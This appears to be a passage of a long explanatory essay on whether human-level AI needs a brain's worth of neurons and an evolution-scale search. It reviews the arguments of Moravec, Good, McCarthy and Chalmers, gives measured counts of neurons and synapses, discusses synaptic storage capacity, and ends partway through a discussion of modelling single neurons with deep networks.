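# How many neurons and how much evolution would it take to build human-level intelligence?

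## The argument and the quantities it uses

For most of the history of computing, the human brain was the only working example of human-level intelligence (intelligence at least equal to an average person's), and natural selection was the only process known to have produced it. People who wanted to judge how hard it would be to build another example therefore measured the brain. They reasoned that a machine with human-level intelligence would need about as many artificial neurons and connections as the brain has biological ones. They also argued that, because nobody knows how those parts must fit together, finding the right arrangement would take a search on the scale of natural selection.

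The argument is attractive because it turns a question about intelligence into one about quantities. One can count neurons, multiply by the computation each one needs, and estimate when computers could supply the total. Optimists have used this method to argue that computers would soon be powerful enough, while sceptics have pointed to the same quantities and doubted that anyone could repeat billions of years of evolution.

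### Neurons, parameters and operations

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends signals on. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, a sensory neuron in the thigh carries a signal to the spinal cord, where a motor neuron receives it and makes the muscle contract. The junction where one neuron acts on another is called a synapse, or connection, and its strength can change.

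An artificial neuron is far simpler than a biological one. It is a function that multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum, often after applying a rule such as replacing negative sums with zero. For example, a neuron with the inputs 2 and 3 and the weights 0.5 and −0.2 passes on 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−0.2) = 0.4. The weights are parameters, the adjustable numbers in an artificial network. Most parameters are connection strengths, so they correspond loosely to synapses rather than neurons.

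That sum took two multiplications and one addition, or 3 FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step. FLOP counts total operations, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a rate. If the neuron repeats its sum ten times a second, it runs at 30 FLOP/s and uses 1,800 FLOP in a minute. Confusing the two makes any comparison with biology wrong, because a brain's speed is a rate and the size of a search is a total. Even a slow computer can reach any total if it runs for long enough. Estimates of both quantities often differ by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

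Training means adjusting a network's parameters before anyone uses it, and training compute is the total FLOP this takes. The usual method is gradient descent, which calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, then changes each one slightly in that direction. Suppose the neuron above should have passed on 1 instead of 0.4. Raising either weight would help, but raising the second would help more because it multiplies the larger input. One small step might change the weights to 0.524 and −0.164, which raises the output to 0.556. Training repeats such steps over very many examples.

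An evolutionary algorithm could adjust the same two weights without computing which direction to change them. It would make, for example, a hundred copies of the neuron with random changes to the weights, score each copy by how close its output comes to 1, keep the ten best, copy those with new random changes, and repeat. The scoring rule is called the fitness function. The choice of method hardly matters with two weights but matters a great deal with billions, because gradient descent computes a correction for every parameter from each example, while the evolutionary algorithm produces only a score for each copy.

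### From Turing to Moravec

Alan Turing (1950) anticipated both halves of the argument in the article that proposed testing machines by whether they could pass for a person in typed conversation. Turing cited estimates of the brain's storage capacity between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits, leaned towards the low end, and expected 10^9, below even the lowest estimate, to be enough for the test. To search for a machine that could pass, Turing suggested building a "child machine" and educating it, then trying another and seeing whether it learned better. The machine's structure would correspond to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Turing hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness need not wait for a random mutation to fix it.

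In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) estimated that the human cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 10 billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals. From this he guessed that an intelligent machine would cost 10^8.7 dollars, give or take a factor of ten (reproduced in Open Philanthropy, 2016). That is about 500 million dollars, or five cents a neuron. He guessed 1978 as the date, and cautioned that his cost figure might be too high because electronic parts would run a million times faster than neurons.

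Good also made an argument from evolution that sharply reduces the search. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form. He concluded that the main difficulty must be building something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby's intelligence would then follow "at many times the expense", and a Newton's for a little more.

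Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the price was two hundred times higher. Good now imagined simulating every neuron of a brain at ten dollars each, for a total of a hundred billion dollars. That implies ten billion neurons, though the same article puts the cortex at only five billion. More importantly, Good concedes a few pages later that neurons are unreliable and that the brain may perform far more operations than a machine made of reliable parts would need. If so, a count of neurons overstates the cost by an unknown amount.

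Hans Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, an essay written at Stanford University in May of that year, turned these scattered estimates into an argument. Moravec was working on computer vision and had concluded that the field's disappointing progress had a simple cause: its computers were about a million times too slow. One route to that figure ran through the retina, the other through a count of neurons. A revised version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), gives the neuron half in its plainest form. A hundred neurons run most animals that stay fixed in one place, a thousand are adequate for slugs and worms, a million usually allow the fast but stereotyped behaviour of a bee, and vision with images requires a billion. All the animals that Moravec judged near-human in intelligence had about a hundred billion. (The calculation of the brain's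 power in the same essay assumes 40 billion, each simply on or off and able to switch every millisecond. Nobody in 1978 had a firm count.)

Moravec supported the evolutionary half of the argument by explaining why a blind search could succeed. Finding the best arrangement of a set of parts usually means examining a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the number of parts. Thirty parts with two settings each allow 2^30 arrangements, about a billion. Building in stages takes far fewer trials. Three sub-assemblies of ten parts take 3 × 2^10 trials, about 3,000, plus a few more to fit them together. Evolution built in stages, from molecules to cells to organs to animals, and Moravec argued that engineers can do the same. The 1978 version adds that if something evolved, then designing an equally good one "is not an impossibly difficult task". Birds, bats and insects had shown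 that flight was possible before any person flew, and animals had now shown that intelligence was possible. Moravec expected that within ten years a million dollars would buy computing power equivalent to a human being's.

### McCarthy's objections

John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976). He thought that even a billion times the existing processing power, a thousand times what Moravec asked for, would not guarantee human-level intelligence if researchers had only the ideas of 1976. He also thought the computers of 1976 could already achieve it if programmed well enough. But he allowed that the shortest path might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

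One of the objections uses Moravec's own arithmetic. If human vision amounts to a thousand simple operations on a million-point image, and a computer of the day needed 160 seconds for each operation, then it could process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. Somebody should therefore have been able to demonstrate human-quality vision on a single picture, but nobody had. This suggests that researchers lacked the right program.

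The objection is a good one, and the 1978 version in effect answers it. Moravec's vision program took minutes to process each image, and judging a change to it took tens of images, so each test took hours. Ideas that slowed the program by another factor of ten or a hundred were impractical to test, because one trial would last days or weeks. Finding a program by trying thousands that fail takes much more computing than running the finished program once, and McCarthy's 44 hours covers only that single run.

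McCarthy also called it fallacious to argue for neural nets on the grounds that animals have them, because "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution." This may be unfair to Moravec, who was comparing nerve cells with hormones in that passage, as McCarthy half suspected. McCarthy's general point, that engineers can design things that could never have evolved, still stands, and it is compatible with Moravec's inference that they can design whatever did evolve. If both are right, the brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but it remains an open question whether a machine must resemble the brain to have it.

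Neither man changed his position much. In *Ripples and Puddles*, a later essay, Moravec granted that existing hardware might seem sufficient for reasoning, but called the idea "preposterous for sensing". McCarthy (2007), in *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?*, still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". No one has written such a program or shown that it cannot exist.

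### Evolution as a premise

The evolutionary half got its standard philosophical form from David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce artificial intelligence of that level before long.
3. Therefore, unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it, there will be such artificial intelligence before long.

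"Before long" means within centuries. The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise, which Chalmers supported by noting that evolution has no foresight, so beings with some foresight should be able to produce intelligence much faster. He also listed possible objections, including that evolution may have needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. To address these, he added "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so anyone who believes in extraordinary luck must reject the first premise instead of the second. This change makes the argument's structure clearer, but it gives no reason to think that the luck was ordinary.

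In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012) challenged that point and also distinguished two arguments that people had been conflating. Both arguments start from the premises that evolution produced human intelligence and that, if it did, producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. By non-hard they mean that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, so that most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In the hard case, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces it.

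After that shared start, the next step in the argument from problem difficulty is that what is non-hard for blind evolution cannot be extremely difficult for engineers, whatever methods they use. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this step needs its own evidence about how good engineers are. It also must not rely on too much optimism about engineers, because anyone confident that they can solve even problems that would defeat evolution doesn't need to mention evolution.

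The argument from evolutionary algorithms adds the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much optimisation as natural selection performed in producing humans. Researchers could then run the search again without relying on human cleverness. Unlike the argument from problem difficulty, this argument requires an estimate of the size of evolution's search.

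Both versions share a weakness in the word "non-hard". Every civilisation that asks how it arose will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, whether that is common or extremely rare. This is called an observation selection effect. Because of it, Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, made the evolutionary argument secondary to the argument that people will eventually be able to copy a brain in software. Chalmers added that the evolutionary argument never required replaying all of evolution, only some process similar enough to produce an intelligent system.

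### Four premises, and two ways to read them

Put together, the neuron half and the evolutionary half rest on four premises:

- The size premise: human-level cognition needs about as many neurons and connections as the brain has.
- The conversion premise: artificial units can replace biological ones at a known rate, in the simplest version one for one. Good's ten dollars per artificial neuron assumes this, and so does Moravec's treatment of each neuron as a switch.
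- The search premise: finding the right arrangement takes a search about as large as natural selection's.
- The no-luck premise: evolution's success on Earth was typical of what such a search achieves, and no rare accident.

The premises about size and search contain the words "needs" and "takes", which are ambiguous. They can mean that a brain's worth of parts and an evolution's worth of search would be enough, which sets an upper bound on the resources required, or that nothing much less would be enough, which sets a lower bound.

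A single example can support a ceiling on the number of neurons needed. Human beings exist, so a brain's worth of neurons, arranged in some way, is enough for human-level intelligence. Applying this ceiling to machines requires a conversion rate that allows enough artificial neurons for each real one. If one real neuron does the work of a thousand artificial ones, a network that matches the brain one for one may fall far short. A ceiling on the search also requires the no-luck premise, which is that evolution on Earth was not unusually lucky. If it was, a second search of equal size would probably fail. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how much computing power is *sufficient* to match the brain's capabilities, which is a question about the ceiling.

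One example cannot establish a floor, because a floor is a claim about every possible design and every possible way of finding one. The number of neurons people have does not show that half as many would fail, any more than an albatross's wingspan shows how small an aircraft can be. Evidence for a floor would have to come from a general reason why smaller systems or shorter searches cannot work, or at least from a long record of well-designed attempts that failed because they were too small. The conversion rate for a floor must err on the low side, since overrating the biological neuron would push the floor too high. A single smaller system with the same abilities would lower the floor but leave the ceiling unchanged.

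Moravec relied on both readings. His forecast of human equivalence in ten years assumes that matching the brain's computing power is enough. His diagnosis that research was failing because its machines were a million times too slow assumes that something close to that power is required. McCarthy doubted both assumptions. He thought that a billion-fold increase might not be enough, and that an increase might not be required at all. Moravec's essay gives some support to the second doubt. He concedes that building in stages probably uses more parts than the best design would, and that there is presumably a "vastly smaller and more efficient" way to construct the equivalent of a human being, which evolution has not had the time or space to find.

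## How many neurons and connections brains have, and whether intelligence follows the number

The size premise depends on how many neurons and connections the human brain has, but for most of the argument's history nobody had measured either for a whole brain. Published estimates ran from 3 billion neurons in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, then settled at 100 billion around 1991. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, the Oxford mathematician Goriely (2024) found no clear study behind the 100 billion figure.

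### Counting neurons

Anatomists can estimate the number of neurons in a brain by slicing it thinly, counting the cells in small random samples and scaling up, a method called stereology. Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, explain that such methods replaced older ones that were slow and often biased. Whole brains are still difficult to count this way because the density of neurons varies so much between regions.

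In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a method that removes this variation by turning the tissue into a uniform liquid. *All brains are made of this* describes how researchers break up preserved brain tissue in a detergent that dissolves the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells. The researchers shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, count those in a small sample and scale up to the full volume. To find what share came from neurons, they add an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most kinds of neuron. For example, if 200 millilitres of liquid hold 5 million nuclei per millilitre and half of them carry NeuN, the tissue had a billion cells, of which 500 million were neurons. The method misses a few kinds of neuron that lack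 NeuN, but these are too rare to affect the total much.

In 2009 Herculano-Houzel's group reported an average of 86 billion neurons in the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. About 69 billion were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts the cerebral cortex at about 16 billion, or 19 per cent of the total. The rest of the brain had under a billion. Good's 1962 guess of 10 billion for the cortex was therefore too low, but by less than a factor of two.

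Goriely objects that four brains are too few to support such a precise figure. The four counts ranged from 79 to 95 billion, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. Dividing that by the square root of four gives a standard error of about 4 billion. For a sample of four, the 95 per cent confidence interval, the usual range of uncertainty around an average, extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the average. The data therefore show only that the average is probably between 73 and 99 billion.

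The only other whole-brain count that Goriely found adds to the doubt about the usual figure. Lent's group used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and got an average of 67 billion neurons, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter, and scaling up by weight would raise their average to 79 billion. But weight did not predict the number of neurons among the five. The lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons, while the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion. In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, Lent (2025) defended the usual figure against these criticisms, even though his own group's five brains averaged well below it.

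Nine brains are a small sample for one of the most quoted numbers in neuroscience. But the disputed estimates differ by less than a factor of two, which matters little when the argument only depends on orders of magnitude.

### Counting connections

Synapses in dense tissue are too small and crowded to count reliably with ordinary microscopes, so researchers use electron microscopes to estimate the number in a small volume, then scale up to the whole region. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) describes a careful version of this method that separately samples four regions of the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the cerebral cortex. The best-known total for the neocortex, about 1.5 × 10^14 synapses, appeared in *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003). It corresponds to about 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, according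 to *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological quantities.

Many writers say the whole brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, but the upper end has weak support. *Scale of the Human Brain*, a review by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found the range stated without a source. It also suggests that Wikipedia's figure of 7 × 10^14, the product of 100 billion neurons and 7,000 synapses per neuron, may be wrong. The 7,000 is an average for neurons in the cortex, but most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which receive only about four inputs each. Another high figure, 3.6 × 10^14 for the cortex alone, assumes 29,800 synapses per neuron, but BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex* notes that this number does not appear in the study usually cited for it.

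Two recent maps of brain tissue provide an independent check. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) maps a cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons removed from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach diseased tissue underneath. The team cut the sample into 5,019 slices, photographed each with an electron microscope and used software to trace the cells across slices. The sample contained 16,087 neurons, and the software detected about 150 million synapses. People checking the results found that the software had missed 11 per cent of excitatory synapses, which make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and 35 per cent of inhibitory ones, which make it less likely. It had also marked some synapses that did not exist and mistaken some of one type for the other. After correcting for these errors,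 the team estimated that there were 153 million synapses.

That works out at about 9,500 synapses per neuron. Multiplying that by the cortex's 16 billion neurons gives 1.5 × 10^14 synapses, the same as the older total. The agreement is partly luck, because scaling up by volume gives only 7 × 10^13, assuming that the human cortex's roughly 500 cubic centimetres of grey matter have the same synapse density as the sample. The two methods disagree because the sample had about a third fewer neurons per unit volume than earlier work had suggested, and because it included some white matter, which consists mostly of long-distance fibres.

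Other samples are denser than the 2024 map, which averages 0.15 synapses per cubic micrometre. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* reports densities from 0.35 in one deep layer of the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory, to 0.76 in part of the temporal lobe. At those densities, the whole cortex would have between 1.8 and 3.8 × 10^14 synapses. To reach 10^15, it would need about 2 per cubic micrometre, more than twice the highest of these values. The rest of the brain is unlikely to make up the difference. Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide*, found that synapses are dense in the cortex but sparse in the cerebellum, where most neurons are. A total of 1 to 4 × 10^14 therefore fits the measurements better than 10^15.

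For the second map, from a mouse, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, detected 524 million synapses in a slightly smaller block, over three times as many as in the human one. But mouse neurons are packed much more densely. In the larger of the block's two parts, 337 million synapses were shared among roughly 84,000 neurons, or about 4,000 each, less than half the human figure. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* likewise reports that neurons in the upper layers of the human cortex have more excitatory synapses than those of rodents. Comparing neuron counts therefore understates how much more circuitry a human cortex has than a mouse's.

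The human map also shows that the number of synapses connecting two neurons varies. When an axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's output) reached another cell, it formed a single synapse 96.5 per cent of the time, but one axon made 53 synapses on the same neuron. The researchers do not know what these rare, strong links do, and a total synapse count does not distinguish them from single-synapse links.

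### What a synapse can store

To estimate how much information a brain's synapses can store, we need to know how many different strengths each synapse can have, as well as how many synapses there are. A synapse that could only be on or off would store one bit, while one that the brain could reliably set to any of sixteen strengths would store four bits, because 2^4 = 16.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured this precision by comparing pairs of synapses that joined the same axon to the same branch of a neuron. They found these pairs in a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. The two synapses in each pair have had the same history of signals, so they should be equally strong if experience sets strength precisely. The researchers could not measure strength directly,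 so they used the volume of the spine head, the small bulb on which the synapse sits, because it tracks strength closely.

The synapses in each pair were nearly identical in size, typically varying by about 8 per cent around the pair's average. Across all the synapses, the largest spine head had sixty times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated that the brain could distinguish about 26 sizes within this range, which is 4.7 bits. As a rough check, 26 steps, each 17 per cent larger than the last, cover about a sixtyfold range.

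The main weakness is the small sample, with only ten usable pairs from the block and seven more from two other animals. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the same block with a method that needs fewer assumptions about noise. They found 24 distinguishable sizes, give or take about five. Each synapse would hold 4.59 bits if all 24 sizes were equally common, but some were more common than others, which lowers the figure to 4.1. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* used another method on several kinds of mammal and estimated 1.9 to 3.4 bits. A fair summary is 2 to 5 bits, as long as human synapses resemble those of the other mammals.

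With 1.5 × 10^14 synapses at 4.7 bits each, the cortex could store about 7 × 10^14 bits, or 88 terabytes. The estimate ranges from about 18 terabytes, using 2 bits per synapse and the lowest synapse count above, to about 240 terabytes, using 5 bits and the highest count. Turing's range for the brain's capacity went up to 10^15 bits, and he favoured the low end, but the modern estimate is near the top.

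These totals cover only the strengths of the connections, not which neurons they join. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, since 2^36 is about 69 billion. *On human nanoscale synaptome* rounds this up to 5 bytes, several times what a synapse's strength requires. Listing the target of every synapse this way would take roughly 750 terabytes. A real brain's wiring can be recorded in less space, because most neurons connect mainly to others nearby, and identifying a neuron within a smaller group takes fewer bits. Wiring can also store information. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* treats the growth of new synapses in new places as a form of memory alongside changes in strength.

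All of these figures are capacities. Like the capacity of a hard drive, they don't show how much of the space is filled or how much of what is stored is useful. Even a perfect count of bits would not show how many a person needs to reason or speak.

### Comparing species

Elephants have more neurons than people but are not cleverer, so intelligence does not depend only on the total number. In 2014 Herculano-Houzel and colleagues dissolved an African elephant's brain to count its neurons and found 257 billion, three times the human number. But 98 per cent of them were in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex had only 5.6 billion, though it was twice as heavy as a human one.

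| Animal | Brain weight | All neurons | Neurons in the cortex, or the pallium in birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Honeybee | 1 mg | 1 million | has neither |

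Herculano-Houzel concluded that intelligence depends on the number of neurons in the cortex, and humans have more of these than elephants do. This explanation fits, but it came after the result. Someone who had expected total neurons to matter could make the numbers fit almost any ranking by choosing a different part of the brain to count. The idea is more convincing if it also holds for animals that weren't used to form it.

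Whales could help test whether intelligence follows the number of cortical neurons, but their counts conflict. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives large-brained species such as whales and elephants 6 to 11 billion cortical neurons, against 12 to 16 billion for humans. In 2014, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues used stereology to estimate 37 billion in long-finned pilot whales, almost twice what the same method finds in people. Herculano-Houzel, extrapolating from the whales' hoofed relatives, expected far fewer. If the high count is right, cortical neurons alone do not produce human-level intelligence, unless pilot whales are much cleverer than anyone has shown. That is hard to rule out completely, because they have no hands and few people have tested them.

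Elephants and whales have more neurons than people on at least one measure but, as far as anyone can tell, are less intelligent. This counts against the idea that enough neurons will produce intelligence however they are arranged, but it doesn't show whether a smaller brain could match human intelligence. Evidence for that has to come from small brains that do impressive things.

Seweryn Olkowicz, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted neurons in 28 bird species in 2016 and found that they are packed extremely densely in parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows. A macaw's pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds roughly to the cortex, has slightly more neurons than a macaque's cortex, although the macaw's brain weighs about a quarter as much. Brain size is also a poor guide to neuron count among mammals. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* compares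 eight carnivorans, the group that includes cats, dogs and bears, and reports that a brown bear has about as many cortical neurons as a cat, although the bear's cortex is roughly ten times as large.

In 2007 Robert Deaner and colleagues combined the results of earlier learning and problem-solving experiments on 24 groups of primates. Overall brain size predicted performance better than brain size relative to body size did. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues published the results of two self-control tests given to 567 animals from 36 species. In one test, an animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The researchers then swap in a transparent tube, and the animal has to keep using the open end instead of reaching straight for the visible food and bumping into the wall. Species with larger brains did better, and absolute size again predicted performance better than relative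 size.

Neither study counted neurons. Herculano-Houzel argued in 2017 that scores like MacLean's follow the number of neurons in the cortex or pallium more closely than they follow brain size. In 2022, Daniel Sol and colleagues counted neurons in 111 bird species and compared the counts with published reports of wild birds finding new foods or new ways to get them. They similarly found that species with more neurons in the pallium innovated more often.

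These correlations are evidence that neuron numbers matter, but they cannot establish a minimum for human-level intelligence. Related species share many traits besides neuron number, so the studies contain fewer independent comparisons than species. The tests are also narrow. In 2016, Can Kabadayi and colleagues found that ravens did as well as chimpanzees on the transparent tube test, although chimpanzees have around five times as many neurons in the cortex as ravens have in the pallium. Either the extra neurons do not help with self-control or, more likely, the test is too easy to separate the two species. No animal in these studies has language or does mathematics, so extending the trend to humans means extrapolating beyond all the other species.

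A honeybee has about a million neurons, and a human brain has more than 80,000 times as many. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to fly towards whichever of two colours matched one they had just seen. The bees then applied the same rule to smells, which suggests that they had learned something like "choose the same one". In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues taught bumblebees to roll a small ball to a target for sugar. Bees that had watched another bee do it learned faster, and some improved on the demonstration by choosing a ball closer to the target.

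Before such experiments, many researchers assumed that learning rules like "same" and "different" required a much larger brain. They were wrong by several orders of magnitude, which is a reason for caution about claims that a given ability requires billions of neurons. But a bee learns only a few such things, in settings that experimenters have carefully simplified, while a person learns tens of thousands of words and can combine them in new ways. The bee is evidence that a single ability can require few neurons, but it doesn't show how many are needed to have so many abilities at once.

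### Comparing people

Comparing people with one another avoids some of these problems, because they share a body plan and can take the same tests. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of brain volume and intelligence-test scores, covering more than 8,000 people, and found a correlation of 0.24. Gideon Nave and colleagues found 0.19 in a 2019 analysis of more than 13,000 British volunteers. With a correlation of 0.24, volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. If two people were picked at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher score about 58 times in 100.

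The effect is small and concerns brain volume, and a heavier brain need not contain more neurons, as the five women's brains suggest. Nobody can count the neurons in a living person, and the people whose brains researchers have dissolved rarely left detailed test scores, so the correlation between neuron number and intelligence within humans is essentially unknown.

Indirect evidence suggests that intelligence isn't simply proportional to the number of neurons in the cortex. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of cortical neurons, with counts ranging from 10 to 25 billion, 14.7 to 32 billion and 7.2 to 14.4 billion. In each study, some people had about twice as many neurons as others. Measurement error must explain part of this. But if even half of the variation is real, ordinary people's counts differ so much that, if intelligence were proportional to them, the effect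 would be far too large to miss. Ageing provides similar evidence. *Aging and the human neocortex* reports that the number of neurons in the neocortex differs by less than 10 per cent between the ages of 20 and 90, while average scores on tests of quick reasoning about unfamiliar problems fall considerably.

The most direct evidence about the minimum number of neurons needed for human-level intelligence comes from people missing a large part of the brain. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire cerebral hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy, usually in childhood. This leaves about half of the cortex, or roughly 8 billion neurons if the person started with an average number. In 1975 Aaron Smith and Oscar Sugar described a man who at age five had lost his left hemisphere, which usually handles language. By his mid-twenties he had above-average verbal intelligence and had completed university.

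Such outcomes are unusual. Margaret Pulsifer and colleagues followed 71 children who had this operation, and reported in 2004 that many had serious intellectual disabilities and that results depended heavily on the disease that had made surgery necessary. Because the disease and the seizures also do damage, it is hard to say how much harm losing a hemisphere does on average. But the minimum amount of cortex needed doesn't depend on the average, and one person with half a cortex and normal intelligence is enough to show that a whole cortex is not required.

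Wiring seems to be part of the explanation. In 2019, Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had lost a hemisphere as children and were doing well. The remaining half contained the same functional networks as other people's brains, but the links between networks were stronger. Nobody knows whether those stronger links made up for the missing half.

Losing the cerebellum removes many more neurons. In 2015 Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman in China who had been born without one. She did not speak clearly until she was six or walk until she was seven, and she still had an unsteady gait, slurred speech and a mild intellectual impairment. If the rest of her brain had an average number of neurons, she had about 17 billion instead of 86 billion.

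Her impairments show that the cerebellum matters for thinking as well as movement. But she was missing four-fifths of the usual number of neurons and a much smaller share of human abilities. Human-like thought can therefore largely do without most of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so the cortex's 16 billion would be a better starting point for someone building a machine. The man with one hemisphere suggests that half of those can be enough. Together, these cases lower the estimated biological minimum by perhaps a factor of ten, from 86 billion neurons to something like 8 billion, though no known person has lived without both a hemisphere and the cerebellum.

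Whether human-level intelligence could need even fewer neurons may depend on what each neuron does. In 2018, Natalia Goriounova and colleagues reported that epilepsy patients who scored higher on intelligence tests had longer and more branched dendrites in tissue removed during surgery. The same year, Erhan Genç and colleagues used brain scans of 259 healthy people to estimate how densely dendrites fill the cortex, and found that people with higher scores had sparser dendrites. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because one concerns individual cells and the other a whole region. But they leave unclear whether more intelligent people have more elaborate neurons or a more economical arrangement of them.

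## How many artificial units it takes to match one biological neuron

Good and Moravec both treated a real neuron as equal to one artificial unit. Many readers took an experiment published in 2021 to show that matching a neuron takes closer to a thousand units, but later researchers imitated the same cell with a far smaller model. The estimates differ mainly because they are based on different standards for what the artificial units must reproduce. Copying every signal a neuron sends takes much more computation than copying its average activity, and artificial units may be able to perform the neuron's function without doing either.

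### Models of a neuron and what they cost

A biological neuron signals with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. Spikes are nearly identical, so they carry information through their frequency and sometimes their exact timing. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across the cell's membrane, and the neuron fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. An artificial neuron has no voltage and keeps no record of earlier inputs. Researchers often interpret its output as a firing rate.

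The simplest spiking model, integrate-and-fire, adds each input to a voltage that constantly leaks away. Suppose each input adds 5 millivolts and the threshold is 12 millivolts above the resting level. Three inputs within two or three milliseconds make the model fire, but three spread over a second do not, because each leaks away before the next arrives. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich added a second equation, which lets the model reproduce more of what real neurons do, such as firing more slowly as a stimulus continues.

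The more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model uses differential equations to describe the ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms cross the membrane and cause the spike. All these models treat the neuron as a single point, whereas a multi-compartment model divides the dendrites into hundreds of segments, each with its own voltage and channels, and calculates the currents between them.

Carlsmith collected estimates of what such models cost to run, most of them from a comparison that Izhikevich published in 2004:

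| Model | Time between updates | FLOP/s per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron (output rule only) | 10 ms | 100 |
| Integrate-and-fire | 1 ms | 5,000 to 13,000 |
| Izhikevich | 1 ms | 13,000 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 0.1 ms | 1.2 million |
| Multi-compartment | varies | 10^13 (very rough) |

These figures span eleven orders of magnitude and cover only the step from inputs to output. Simulating the synapses takes additional computation. Carlsmith's lower estimate is 1 FLOP each time a spike reaches a synapse, which is enough to add the synapse's strength to the voltage. The higher estimate of 100 FLOP covers complications such as the effect building up and fading over about 20 milliseconds. Because spikes use so much energy, Carlsmith puts the average rate at only 0.1 to 1 per second, although some older estimates assumed 100. At one spike per second, the roughly 9,500 synapses of a human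 cortical neuron would need between 10^4 and 10^6 FLOP/s.

### Imitating a cortical neuron with a deep network

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London tested how large an artificial network must be to behave like one neuron. They trained networks to predict a simulated neuron's output from its input, using a simulation because nobody can control or record all of a living cell's synapses at once. The simulation was a multi-compartment model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, where pyramidal cells are the main type of excitatory neuron. It had 639 compartments, each with one excitatory and one inhibitory input, for a total of 1,278 inputs.

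The researchers fed the model random spikes, at rates comparable to 8,000 excitatory synapses firing once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones firing four times a second. The network received the same spikes and had to predict, for every millisecond, whether the cell would fire and the voltage in its cell body. They first tested the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A single artificial neuron given the last 80 milliseconds of input matched it almost perfectly.

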